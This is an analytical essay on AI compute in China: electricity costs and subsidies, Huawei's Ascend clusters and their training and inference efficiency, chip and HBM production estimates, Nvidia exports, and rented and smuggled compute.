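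For each H100e, the Chinese owner pays $380 a year more for electricity than the American one, despite a much lower price per kilowatt-hour. Weaker chips add roughly 10 to 25 times as much to the cost of equipment and buildings, about $3,700 a year if ChinaTalk's prices apply in both countries and about $9,400 on Epoch's estimates.

Inefficient chips also raise some of those other costs, because each extra kilowatt they draw requires transformers, backup generators, cooling and floor space. At ChinaTalk's construction price, these cost about $6,000 per kilowatt, enough to run a kilowatt load continuously for nearly 14 years at 5 cents per kWh. Cheap construction may therefore help China more than cheap power does.

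A larger benefit of abundant electricity is that it makes old chips worth keeping. An American company with a fixed grid connection may have to remove working chips to free up power for better ones, while a Chinese company that can get more power can run both. If Horinger's equipment stayed in use for seven years instead of five, its annual cost per H100e would fall by $4,500, four times the saving from free electricity. Keeping old chips slows the loss of existing compute but does not help a company get its first chips.

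### Power subsidies for Chinese chips

Some local governments in China already subsidize electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) cites a November 2025 *Financial Times* report that these governments had increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some of the country's largest data centers by up to half. The provinces included Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and data centers with foreign chips did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had faced higher power bills after Beijing stopped them from buying certain Nvidia chips that September.

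The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese chips are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to Wccftech's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity*. This seems to contradict the figures for Zhangbei, where H20s need far more power per H100e than Huawei's chips do at Horinger. The figures probably differ because H100e is a measure of arithmetic performance alone. Nvidia slowed the H20's processor to comply with export rules but kept its memory fast, so it runs trained models much better than you would expect from its H100e rating.

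A chip that is 30 to 50 percent less efficient needs 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work. Halving the price of electricity therefore cancels the whole increase in cost, even for a chip that needs twice as much. The subsidy seems well designed to address the companies' complaint, and it may also draw them to inland provinces that want investment.

Cheaper electricity changes the total cost much less. Fudzilla's *China provides cheap juice for AI datacentres* (2025) puts the subsidized price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kWh, and prices in Ulanqab were even lower by 2026. A site that pays 5 cents per kWh instead of 10 saves $1,150 a year per H100e. That is 6 percent of the combined cost of equipment and electricity on Epoch's estimate for Horinger, or 11 percent at ChinaTalk's prices. For a site of Horinger's size, the local government would give up at most about $93 million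 a year.

Trivium China (2025), a policy research firm, sees the subsidies as an attempt to use one of Beijing's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure. The subsidies make Chinese chips more attractive relative to Nvidia's, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so more demand will not put many more chips into data centers. Some of the benefit may even go to Huawei, since customers with lower power bills can afford to pay more for its chips.

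### The cost of matching one American site

To match the rated output of Colossus 2, a Chinese company would need about 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs. At Horinger's efficiency, the chips would draw 3.9 GW from the grid, including cooling, and use about 34 TWh a year at full load. That electricity would cost $1.7 billion a year and equal 0.3 percent of what China generated in 2025.

The site would cost $64 billion at ChinaTalk's prices and $117 billion at Epoch's, or between half and nearly all of the $119 billion a year that China's planning agency expects the whole national computing network to attract. A determined government could pay that, but the site would also need 1.9 million chips, more than twice the number of 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

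The fourth premise is therefore true of energy, which China can easily supply. The financial cost is a heavier burden, and most of it is for chips and the buildings that house them, which even free electricity would not make cheaper. These calculations also assume that 1.9 million weak chips would deliver their full rated output when working together.

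## Whether many weak chips can do the work of fewer strong ones

Clusters tend to lose a larger share of their rated output as they add chips. The fifth premise is that this loss stays small enough for many weak chips to work as one system. Huawei has come close to achieving this when running finished models, but the evidence on training is more mixed.

### How chips share one model

Large models don't fit on one chip. LongCat-2.0, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At 16 bits each, they would fill the memory of 25 Ascend 910Cs, and training needs far more memory.

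Engineers can divide the work among chips in several ways. They can split each large multiplication among several chips, which then have to combine their partial results at every layer of the model. They can also give different layers to different groups of chips, like stations on an assembly line. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which contain hundreds of smaller networks (the experts) but use only a few for each token. Different chips can hold different experts, and the chips then have to send each token's data to the experts that will process it. Engineers can also copy the whole arrangement and train each copy on different text, which is called data parallelism.

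Huawei combined all four methods to train a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, according to its paper *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). It split each multiplication among a group of 8 chips and the layers among 16 such groups, forming a set of 128 chips. The cluster had room for about 47 of these sets, each working on different text.

In each training step, the copies of the model process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust every parameter. They then average their adjustments, and none can start the next step until that is done, so one slow chip can hold up thousands of others.

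Doubling the number of chips doesn't double the speed of training, because the chips also have to exchange results. Suppose a training step takes 8 seconds of calculation and 2 seconds of exchanging results. With twice as many chips, the calculation takes 4 seconds, but the exchange still takes about 2, because each copy of the model still needs the adjustments for the whole model. The step now takes 6 seconds instead of 10, so it runs only 1.67 times as fast. Engineers can run some of the exchange during the calculation, but rarely all of it.

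A larger batch would keep the added chips busy for longer between exchanges. But Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains that beyond a certain size, adding text to a batch improves the model very little. A company that replaces each strong chip with five weak ones must therefore divide roughly the same batch among five times as many chips.

### Utilization

Utilization is the share of a cluster's rated output that goes to useful operations. To estimate the useful operations in training, engineers multiply the number of tokens by the number of parameters and by six. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers count only the parameters that each token uses.

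A cluster with more rated compute can do less useful work. Suppose one cluster has 10,000 chips rated at 1,000 teraflops each, and another has 20,000 chips rated at 600. The second has 20 percent more rated compute. But if the first reaches 40 percent utilization and the second only 30 percent, the first delivers 4 million teraflops and the second 3.6 million. If breakdowns also stop the first cluster 5 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, those averages fall to 3.8 million and 2.9 million.

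### Huawei's larger networks

Huang had some reason to point to Huawei's skill in networking. AI systems usually connect the chips within a group through a fast network and connect the groups through a slower one. Each of the 72 chips in Nvidia's current rack can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, but only 0.1 to chips outside the rack. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest data traffic within a rack.

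Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links between racks to extend the fast network to 384 chips. Each chip can send only 0.4 terabytes per second, but that is about 0.51 terabytes per second per petaflop of rated output, compared with 0.36 for Nvidia's chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that data traveling between servers gets at least 97 percent of the bandwidth available inside one, with less than a microsecond of added delay.

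Both networks are "non-blocking", meaning all the chips can send at full speed at once, whichever chips they send to. This takes a lot of switches, which fill 4 of the CloudMatrix's 16 racks.

Huawei's SuperPoDs are much larger. The Atlas 950, planned for late 2026, connects 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, planned for a year later, connects 15,488. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network of that size, so it connects the chips in layers. In the Atlas 950, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins 8 pods. Neighboring chips have short, strong connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested.

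How much this matters depends on how much data the work sends between pods. Suppose each chip can send 1 terabyte per second, but the links out of a pod can carry only a quarter of what all its chips can send together. If the chips send everything to other pods, each gets 0.25 terabytes per second and the exchange takes four times as long. If 90 percent of the data stays inside the pod, the links have capacity to spare and don't slow the exchange. The developer's software therefore has to arrange the model across the chips so that most exchanges stay within a pod.

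Huawei advertises bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second per chip for the Atlas 950, slightly more than Nvidia's current 0.9. But that figure measures how much data a chip can put into the network, not how much can reach a chip at the other end. Huawei doesn't publish the bandwidth between a given pair of distant chips or the total bandwidth between one half of the system and the other, so outsiders can't tell how well 8,192 chips would work together on one model.

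Nvidia could also build a layered network of thousands of chips, but it has less reason to because 72 of its chips can do much of the work that Huawei has to spread over hundreds. Nvidia plans to connect 576 chips in 2028.

### Breakdowns

More chips also mean more breakdowns. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 50,000 has one about every 53 minutes. After a failure, engineers replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If each failure wastes 10 minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 4 percent of its time and the larger one about 19 percent. The clusters' thousands of optical links cause further breakdowns, since they fail more often than copper cables.

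Good engineering can keep these losses low. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) states that the company trained an earlier model in 30 days, and that its cluster was available 98.48 percent of that time without anyone fixing faults by hand. No Chinese company has published a comparable figure for a very large cluster of Huawei chips.

### CANN and CUDA

Developers usually write AI programs in a general framework such as PyTorch. Another layer of software, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN, translates these programs into instructions for a particular chip and manages the exchange of data between chips. Poor translation leaves parts of the chip idle, so two chips with the same rating can perform very differently.

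CANN has existed since 2018. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, describe moving existing programs to it as "almost friction-free". But according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

The difference comes mainly from practice. For years the leading AI companies have pushed Nvidia's chips to their limits and found faults and slow spots that Nvidia could then fix. Huawei has had far fewer demanding customers. Export controls are changing that by pushing Chinese developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips and giving them a strong reason to improve the software.

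DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to think the problem is temporary. He reportedly told investors in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript, that the belief that Chinese chips have poor software could be overturned within a year, and that the only core bottleneck was production capacity. DeepSeek was also helping to develop TileLang, a programming tool that makes it easier to adapt models to such chips. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) published the transcript but warned that speech-recognition software had produced it and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Li and Wen's *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for its authenticity. Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to be optimistic, but he also knows the failed attempt better than any outsider.

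### Results in running finished models

Running a model is easier to divide among many chips than training it. The chips don't have to average adjustments to the model across the whole cluster, and separate copies of the model can answer different users without exchanging data.

Weak chips are also at less of a disadvantage here because of how models generate text. The system first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it has to read the parameters in use from memory. At the 910C's memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, reading 40 gigabytes takes 12.5 milliseconds, however fast the processor is. Serving many users together lets each reading produce tokens for several of them, but memory bandwidth often still limits the speed. The Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's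 B300, but only about a seventh of its four-bit arithmetic speed.

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix. They used 96 chips to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Each chip contains two processors, and each of the 320 processors used to generate answers held a single expert. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 running SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models.

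| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | 910C as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 6,288 | 90% |
| Reading prompts, if the experts shared the work perfectly (projected) | 6,688 | 7,417 | 90% |
| Generating answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 89% |

The 910C's rating is 76 percent of the H100's, so the chip did better than its rating implies, and far better than the 60 percent that DeepSeek's researchers had measured. The network probably helped. Exchanging data during the calculation sped up answer generation by only 6 to 9 percent. SGLang's developers had reported a 35 percent gain from the same technique on H100s, whose slower network left more waiting time to eliminate.

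The test has a few weaknesses. Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow tuned and ran their own system, but took the Nvidia figures from tests that others had run with more simultaneous users. They also compared the 910C with a chip from 2022. Still, the result is detailed and plausible, and the model's scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

Outside estimates for newer chips support the same conclusion. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that these chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, and that demand from DeepSeek's paying customers is 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. It also estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated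 token as Nvidia's GB300, a much smaller penalty than its arithmetic rating suggests.

China's largest announced cluster of domestic chips also seems well suited to this work. The Sugon 8000, in the central city of Zhengzhou, has 100,000 AI processors and began operating in the summer of 2026. According to *GT Economic Investigates* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*, it could meet 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens if it only ran models. But the chips can serve users in hundreds of separate groups, so this estimate isn't evidence that all 100,000 can train one model together.

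Weak chips can also help develop a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing time goes into generating the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do independently. If developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, a country with many weak chips will be at less of a disadvantage.

### Results in training

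Huawei's best published evidence on training is its Pangu Ultra MoE run, which reached 30.0 percent utilization on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips with an earlier version of the system. The cluster's speed rose from 610,000 to 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 60 percent more per chip, which is consistent with the gain in utilization.

Most of that gain came from software. The engineers reduced the data sent between servers, transferred more of it while the chips were calculating, and moved the model's experts between chips to even out the load. They also simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that fit the hardware. They chose a design with relatively few layers, each wide, because Ascend chips are better at arithmetic than at moving data. Later refinements raised utilization on a smaller model by another 35 percent in relative terms, according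 to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025).

A utilization of 30 percent is respectable, and Epoch AI assumes the same figure for a hypothetical American training run on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Huawei's engineers, who know the chips better than any customer does, were training Huawei's own model, and 6,000 chips is a small cluster by current standards.

DeepSeek's later work on Ascend chips does not show that the company has solved its earlier problem. DeepSeek adapted V4, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips, and according to Cunningham, Reuters reported that the chips had done some of its training. But "training" can mean pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, or the shorter stages that follow. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one of those shorter stages, in which researchers adjusted all the parameters of V4's smaller version on 128 Ascend 910Cs.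 The run completed all 800 steps without numerical errors, but it used at most 840 million tokens, about 1/40,000 of what Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0.

LongCat-2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle pretraining at scale. Meituan trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens using more than 50,000 domestic chips. Its official description, *LongCat-2.0*, reports that Meituan never had to undo failed training by returning to an earlier version. Meituan has not named the chips, but it disclosed that they have less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, which rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series. Cunningham concludes that they were probably Huawei's older 910B or something similar.

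Meituan has not published its utilization either, but we can estimate it from other figures. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (Yang, 2026) reports that the cluster processed just over a trillion tokens a day once it was running steadily. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 2.9 × 10^23 operations a day, or 67 teraflops per chip. A chip like the 910B is rated at roughly 320 to 390 teraflops, so utilization was about 17 to 21 percent. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the six-operation rule omits some of the computation.

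That estimate is well below Huawei's 30 percent, as expected for a cluster eight times as large. Meituan also reported that it had cut daily failures by more than 70 percent and raised utilization 1.5-fold, but it did not give the starting figures. If the estimate already reflects that increase, utilization began at only 11 to 14 percent.

The run was also small by American standards. Cunningham estimates that it took about 10^25 operations, which Colossus 2 can perform in a little over six hours at 30 percent utilization. Independent tests place LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well behind the leading models. Meituan has shown that a Chinese company can keep 50,000 weak chips working on one model for weeks, which many observers doubted after DeepSeek's failure, but it has not shown that the method works for a run ten or a hundred times larger.

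### Linking distant sites

Data parallelism can also work across data centers in different places, since the copies of the model exchange results only once per step. Epoch AI modeled a 10 GW training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each step would take about 5 seconds to compute. Light would take 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and with enough fiber the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The run would therefore take at most 5 percent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

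Developers have already spread training across multiple data-center buildings on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. The main drawbacks are extra points of failure, more complicated software and the need for permits along the route between sites.

Weak chips make the links between sites slightly less demanding, because when a site takes longer to process its share of a batch, the exchange takes up a smaller part of each step. But linking sites mainly helps a company that can't get enough power in one place, which is more of an American problem than a Chinese one. For China, linking sites would be useful for combining chips that are already scattered across the country.

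Combining Huawei's campus at Horinger with VNET's site in Ulanqab would provide only 14 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, and their chips might not work together. Chinese companies use AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and several other makers, with different software, networks and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across chips from several makers. A national total of Chinese compute therefore overstates what is available for any one training run.

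### How many weak chips replace a strong one

Liang reportedly counted four Huawei chips as equal to one Nvidia chip. Cunningham tested this ratio against the GB300, a version of Blackwell, and found that it varies by task.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Rated arithmetic, or running finished models | 3 to 5 |
| Training the largest models | 8 to 10 |

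The last row is the least certain because it is modeled rather than measured, and it depends on how often a large Ascend cluster would break down. If Huawei's customers could match Nvidia's utilization and reliability, the ratio for training would fall toward the ratio for rated arithmetic. Meituan's low utilization suggests that they have not yet done so. Cunningham notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese AI company, still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

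Colossus 2 has the compute of about 590,000 Blackwell chips. At the ratios above, a Chinese company would need 1.8 to 3 million Ascend chips to match it at running models, so the fifth premise holds fairly well for that work. The company would need 4.7 to 5.9 million to match it at training, far more than the 1.9 million 910Cs that would match Colossus 2's rated output. Better software and networks could reduce that number, but more electricity could not.

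## How many chips China can get

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. To match Colossus 2 at training, a Chinese company would need all of Huawei's output at that rate for three to four years. The sixth premise, that China can get enough weak chips, is therefore the hardest to defend. Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips, and these sources have together supplied them with more compute than Huawei has. But Nvidia has ended its licensed sales to China, and new American rules restrict renting.

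### From silicon to a finished chip

An AI chip consists of memory and processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A packaging company joins them into one unit. Huawei can make only as many chips as its scarcest input allows, whether that is dies, memory or packaging.

SMIC makes the dies for Huawei's newest chips by printing many on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yield for 7-nanometer chips below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

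Large dies have lower yields because a single defect can ruin the whole die. If defects fall at random, the yield shrinks exponentially with area. Epoch AI gives the example of a process in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone-chip dies work. The yield for a die of A square millimeters is then 0.70^(A/137), which is 12 percent at 800 square millimeters.

The same formula shows what Huawei gained by shrinking the dies in its 2026 chips. It gives a yield of 18 percent for the 910C's 665-square-millimeter dies and 35 percent for the 950's 400-square-millimeter dies. A wafer also holds more of the small dies, so it produces more than three times as many good ones. Each small die provides about two-thirds as much compute, so Huawei gets roughly twice as much compute from a wafer. SMIC's actual defect rate is not public, so these yields are illustrative.

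Packaging companies mount the dies and memory on a base with very fine wiring. A fault at this stage can waste every part on the base, and Epoch AI assumes 20 percent of Huawei's chips fail during packaging. But China has decades of experience in packaging and can still import many of the tools.

Memory is harder to get. Since the US extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Huawei has had to rely on stockpiles, smuggled memory and Chinese manufacturers. CXMT, the largest of those manufacturers, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best.

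According to McGuire, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 chips with two dies each, but could finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000, because it had stockpiled foreign memory and obtained more illegally. Huawei had also stockpiled dies, including many of the nearly three million that TSMC illicitly made for it in 2023 and 2024. It will probably use up these stockpiles in 2026.

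### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI builds its estimate for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Units | Approximate compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, including some that smuggled HBM freed up in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
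| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

(The last column uses 0.5 H100e for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C. Its entries fall slightly short of the total because of rounding.)

The figure for the 910C depends on how much of Huawei's HBM stockpile is left. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and the model assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Each 910C uses eight stacks, or ten after allowing for packaging failures. Huawei's production through 2025 would have used 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 chips. Smuggled memory met some of Huawei's needs in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

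About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and those chips provide more than 40 percent of its compute. The smuggling estimate is speculative, but the *Wall Street Journal* has also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips this year.

Half of the chips, the 950PRs, don't use HBM. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei sells it mainly for processing prompts, which takes more arithmetic than data transfer. Using slower memory in half of its output would be a strange choice if HBM were as plentiful as Huang told Dwarkesh Patel, though it doesn't prove a shortage, since Nvidia makes a chip with similar specifications. Huang was closer to the truth when he said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, at least if the total includes the older 910B and this year's output.

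Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Nvidia will make four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip will be more than six times as powerful. Huawei's total computing power will therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei.

McGuire reached a similar share in December 2025 by a different method. He started from public estimates of how many chips Huawei could make and tested a second case with twice as many.

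| | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei's chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's chips, 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | not comparable |
| Nvidia's chips, 2026 | 6.75 million | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, 2026 | under 3% | about 4% | under 4% |

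McGuire considered his high case very aggressive, but for 2025 it matches Epoch AI's current estimate, so the public estimates he started from were probably too low. His estimate of Huawei's share for 2026 still holds up, partly because he assumed that Nvidia would make more chips than Epoch AI now expects. In both of his cases, Huawei's share falls to 1 or 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve faster.

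A comparison between Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other companies in both countries. According to figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba have so far added compute equal to a little over a quarter of Huawei's. If that ratio holds, China would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or 5 percent of Nvidia's output. But Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, mostly in chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

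### Output in 2028 and 2030

To project how many chips Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from a SemiAnalysis forecast of the number of wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. That number rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of this memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more of it. XMC adds a tenth as much, all for Huawei. Because a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, much of each year's growth in wafers counts toward the next year's chip output.

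On these assumptions, Huawei makes just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output of nearly 100 million. Huawei's 4 percent share in 2026 is not comparable, because it includes smuggled memory, the stockpile and chips without HBM. On Chinese HBM alone, its 2026 share is about half a percent. If Huawei also made 750,000 chips with slower memory in 2028, each with twice the performance of a 950, it would add about 760,000 H100e, and its share would still be below 2 percent.

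Memory supply explains less of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei by 2028 than it does in 2026. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, which together give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028 the memory gap narrows to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's chips do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the total gap is still about 100 to 1. Huawei could therefore remain far behind Nvidia even if Chinese memory companies greatly increase their output.

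Huawei does better if we count memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, a sensible measure for many services that run trained models. Using only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4 percent as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

Epoch AI also considers two cases much more favorable to China. In the first, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. That memory would cost over $40 billion, an implausible amount, and Huawei would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. In the second, China's total memory production grows to 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, and 30 percent of them go to HBM, 18 times as many as in late 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

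The 2030 case is a rough calculation about a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. But it matters for the electricity argument, because in that case China would need tens of gigawatts to run the chips Huawei makes in a year, even without large-scale smuggling.

### Licensed chips from Nvidia

Imports could in principle have filled much of the gap. Each H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the three million H200s that McGuire considered for 2026 would have supplied more than three times as much compute as the chips Huawei will make this year.

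Nvidia has sold very few H200s to China. In February, two months after President Trump approved the sales, a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official called the exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

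ByteDance and Tencent received the first large deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August, after Beijing began to approve imports case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. A shortage of electricity can therefore limit Chinese companies' use of chips, but here it did so only because the chips could not go to the mainland.

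Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-center revenue for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, then announced that the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip cost $30,000, China received at most about 110,000 H100e over the two quarters, an eighth of Huawei's output for the year.

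Beijing had refused most of the H200s before Nvidia stopped selling them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The refusals seem to support Huang's claim that China isn't short of chips, although Huawei couldn't meet demand within China, and ByteDance and Tencent accepted the H200s that Beijing allowed. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia. Beijing may be giving up compute in the hope of becoming more independent.

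Feldgoise's explanation for China's refusal of Nvidia chips now looks more convincing than McGuire's. McGuire had considered the refusal of an earlier chip "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better ones, but Beijing kept refusing after Washington offered a much better chip.

### Chips that China rents or smuggles

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. US rules long allowed this, even for chips that could not be exported to China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of this capacity is in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty there is the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

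A Chinese company can train a large model inside one foreign data center, where the chips exchange results locally and only the finished model has to reach China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on chips abroad because of the time data takes to travel, but this objection is weak when the chips are all in one place.

A new US rule on rented compute took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in teraflops times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule counts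 linked data centers together.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a weaker threat than an immediate shutdown. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Overseas data centers with Chinese customers must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

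Rented chips may have been on track to give Chinese companies more compute than Huawei does. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. That is 10 to 14 percent of Nvidia's current annual rate, which would equal 2.4 to 3.3 million H100e of its 2026 output. Not all of those chips would have served Chinese companies, but even half would exceed what Huawei makes in a year.

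If the US enforces the rule, Chinese companies will want more chips at home. That will increase the number of customers waiting for Huawei's chips, but it won't help SMIC or CXMT produce more.

Smuggling is another important source of chips. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that 452,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. An April 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is higher, at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. By that estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China.

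### China's share of the world's compute

Published estimates put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5, 10 or 12.5 percent, differing mainly in what they count.

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, which put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The data cover Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly, and leave out smuggled chips and rented compute. A second estimate uses Epoch AI's data on imports and domestic production to track where chips went. By that estimate, about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

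The table roughly reconciles ChinaTalk's separate figures for each source by adding them one at a time. It compares each running total with the world stock of 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk uses.

| Sources counted | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
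| Plus rented compute abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

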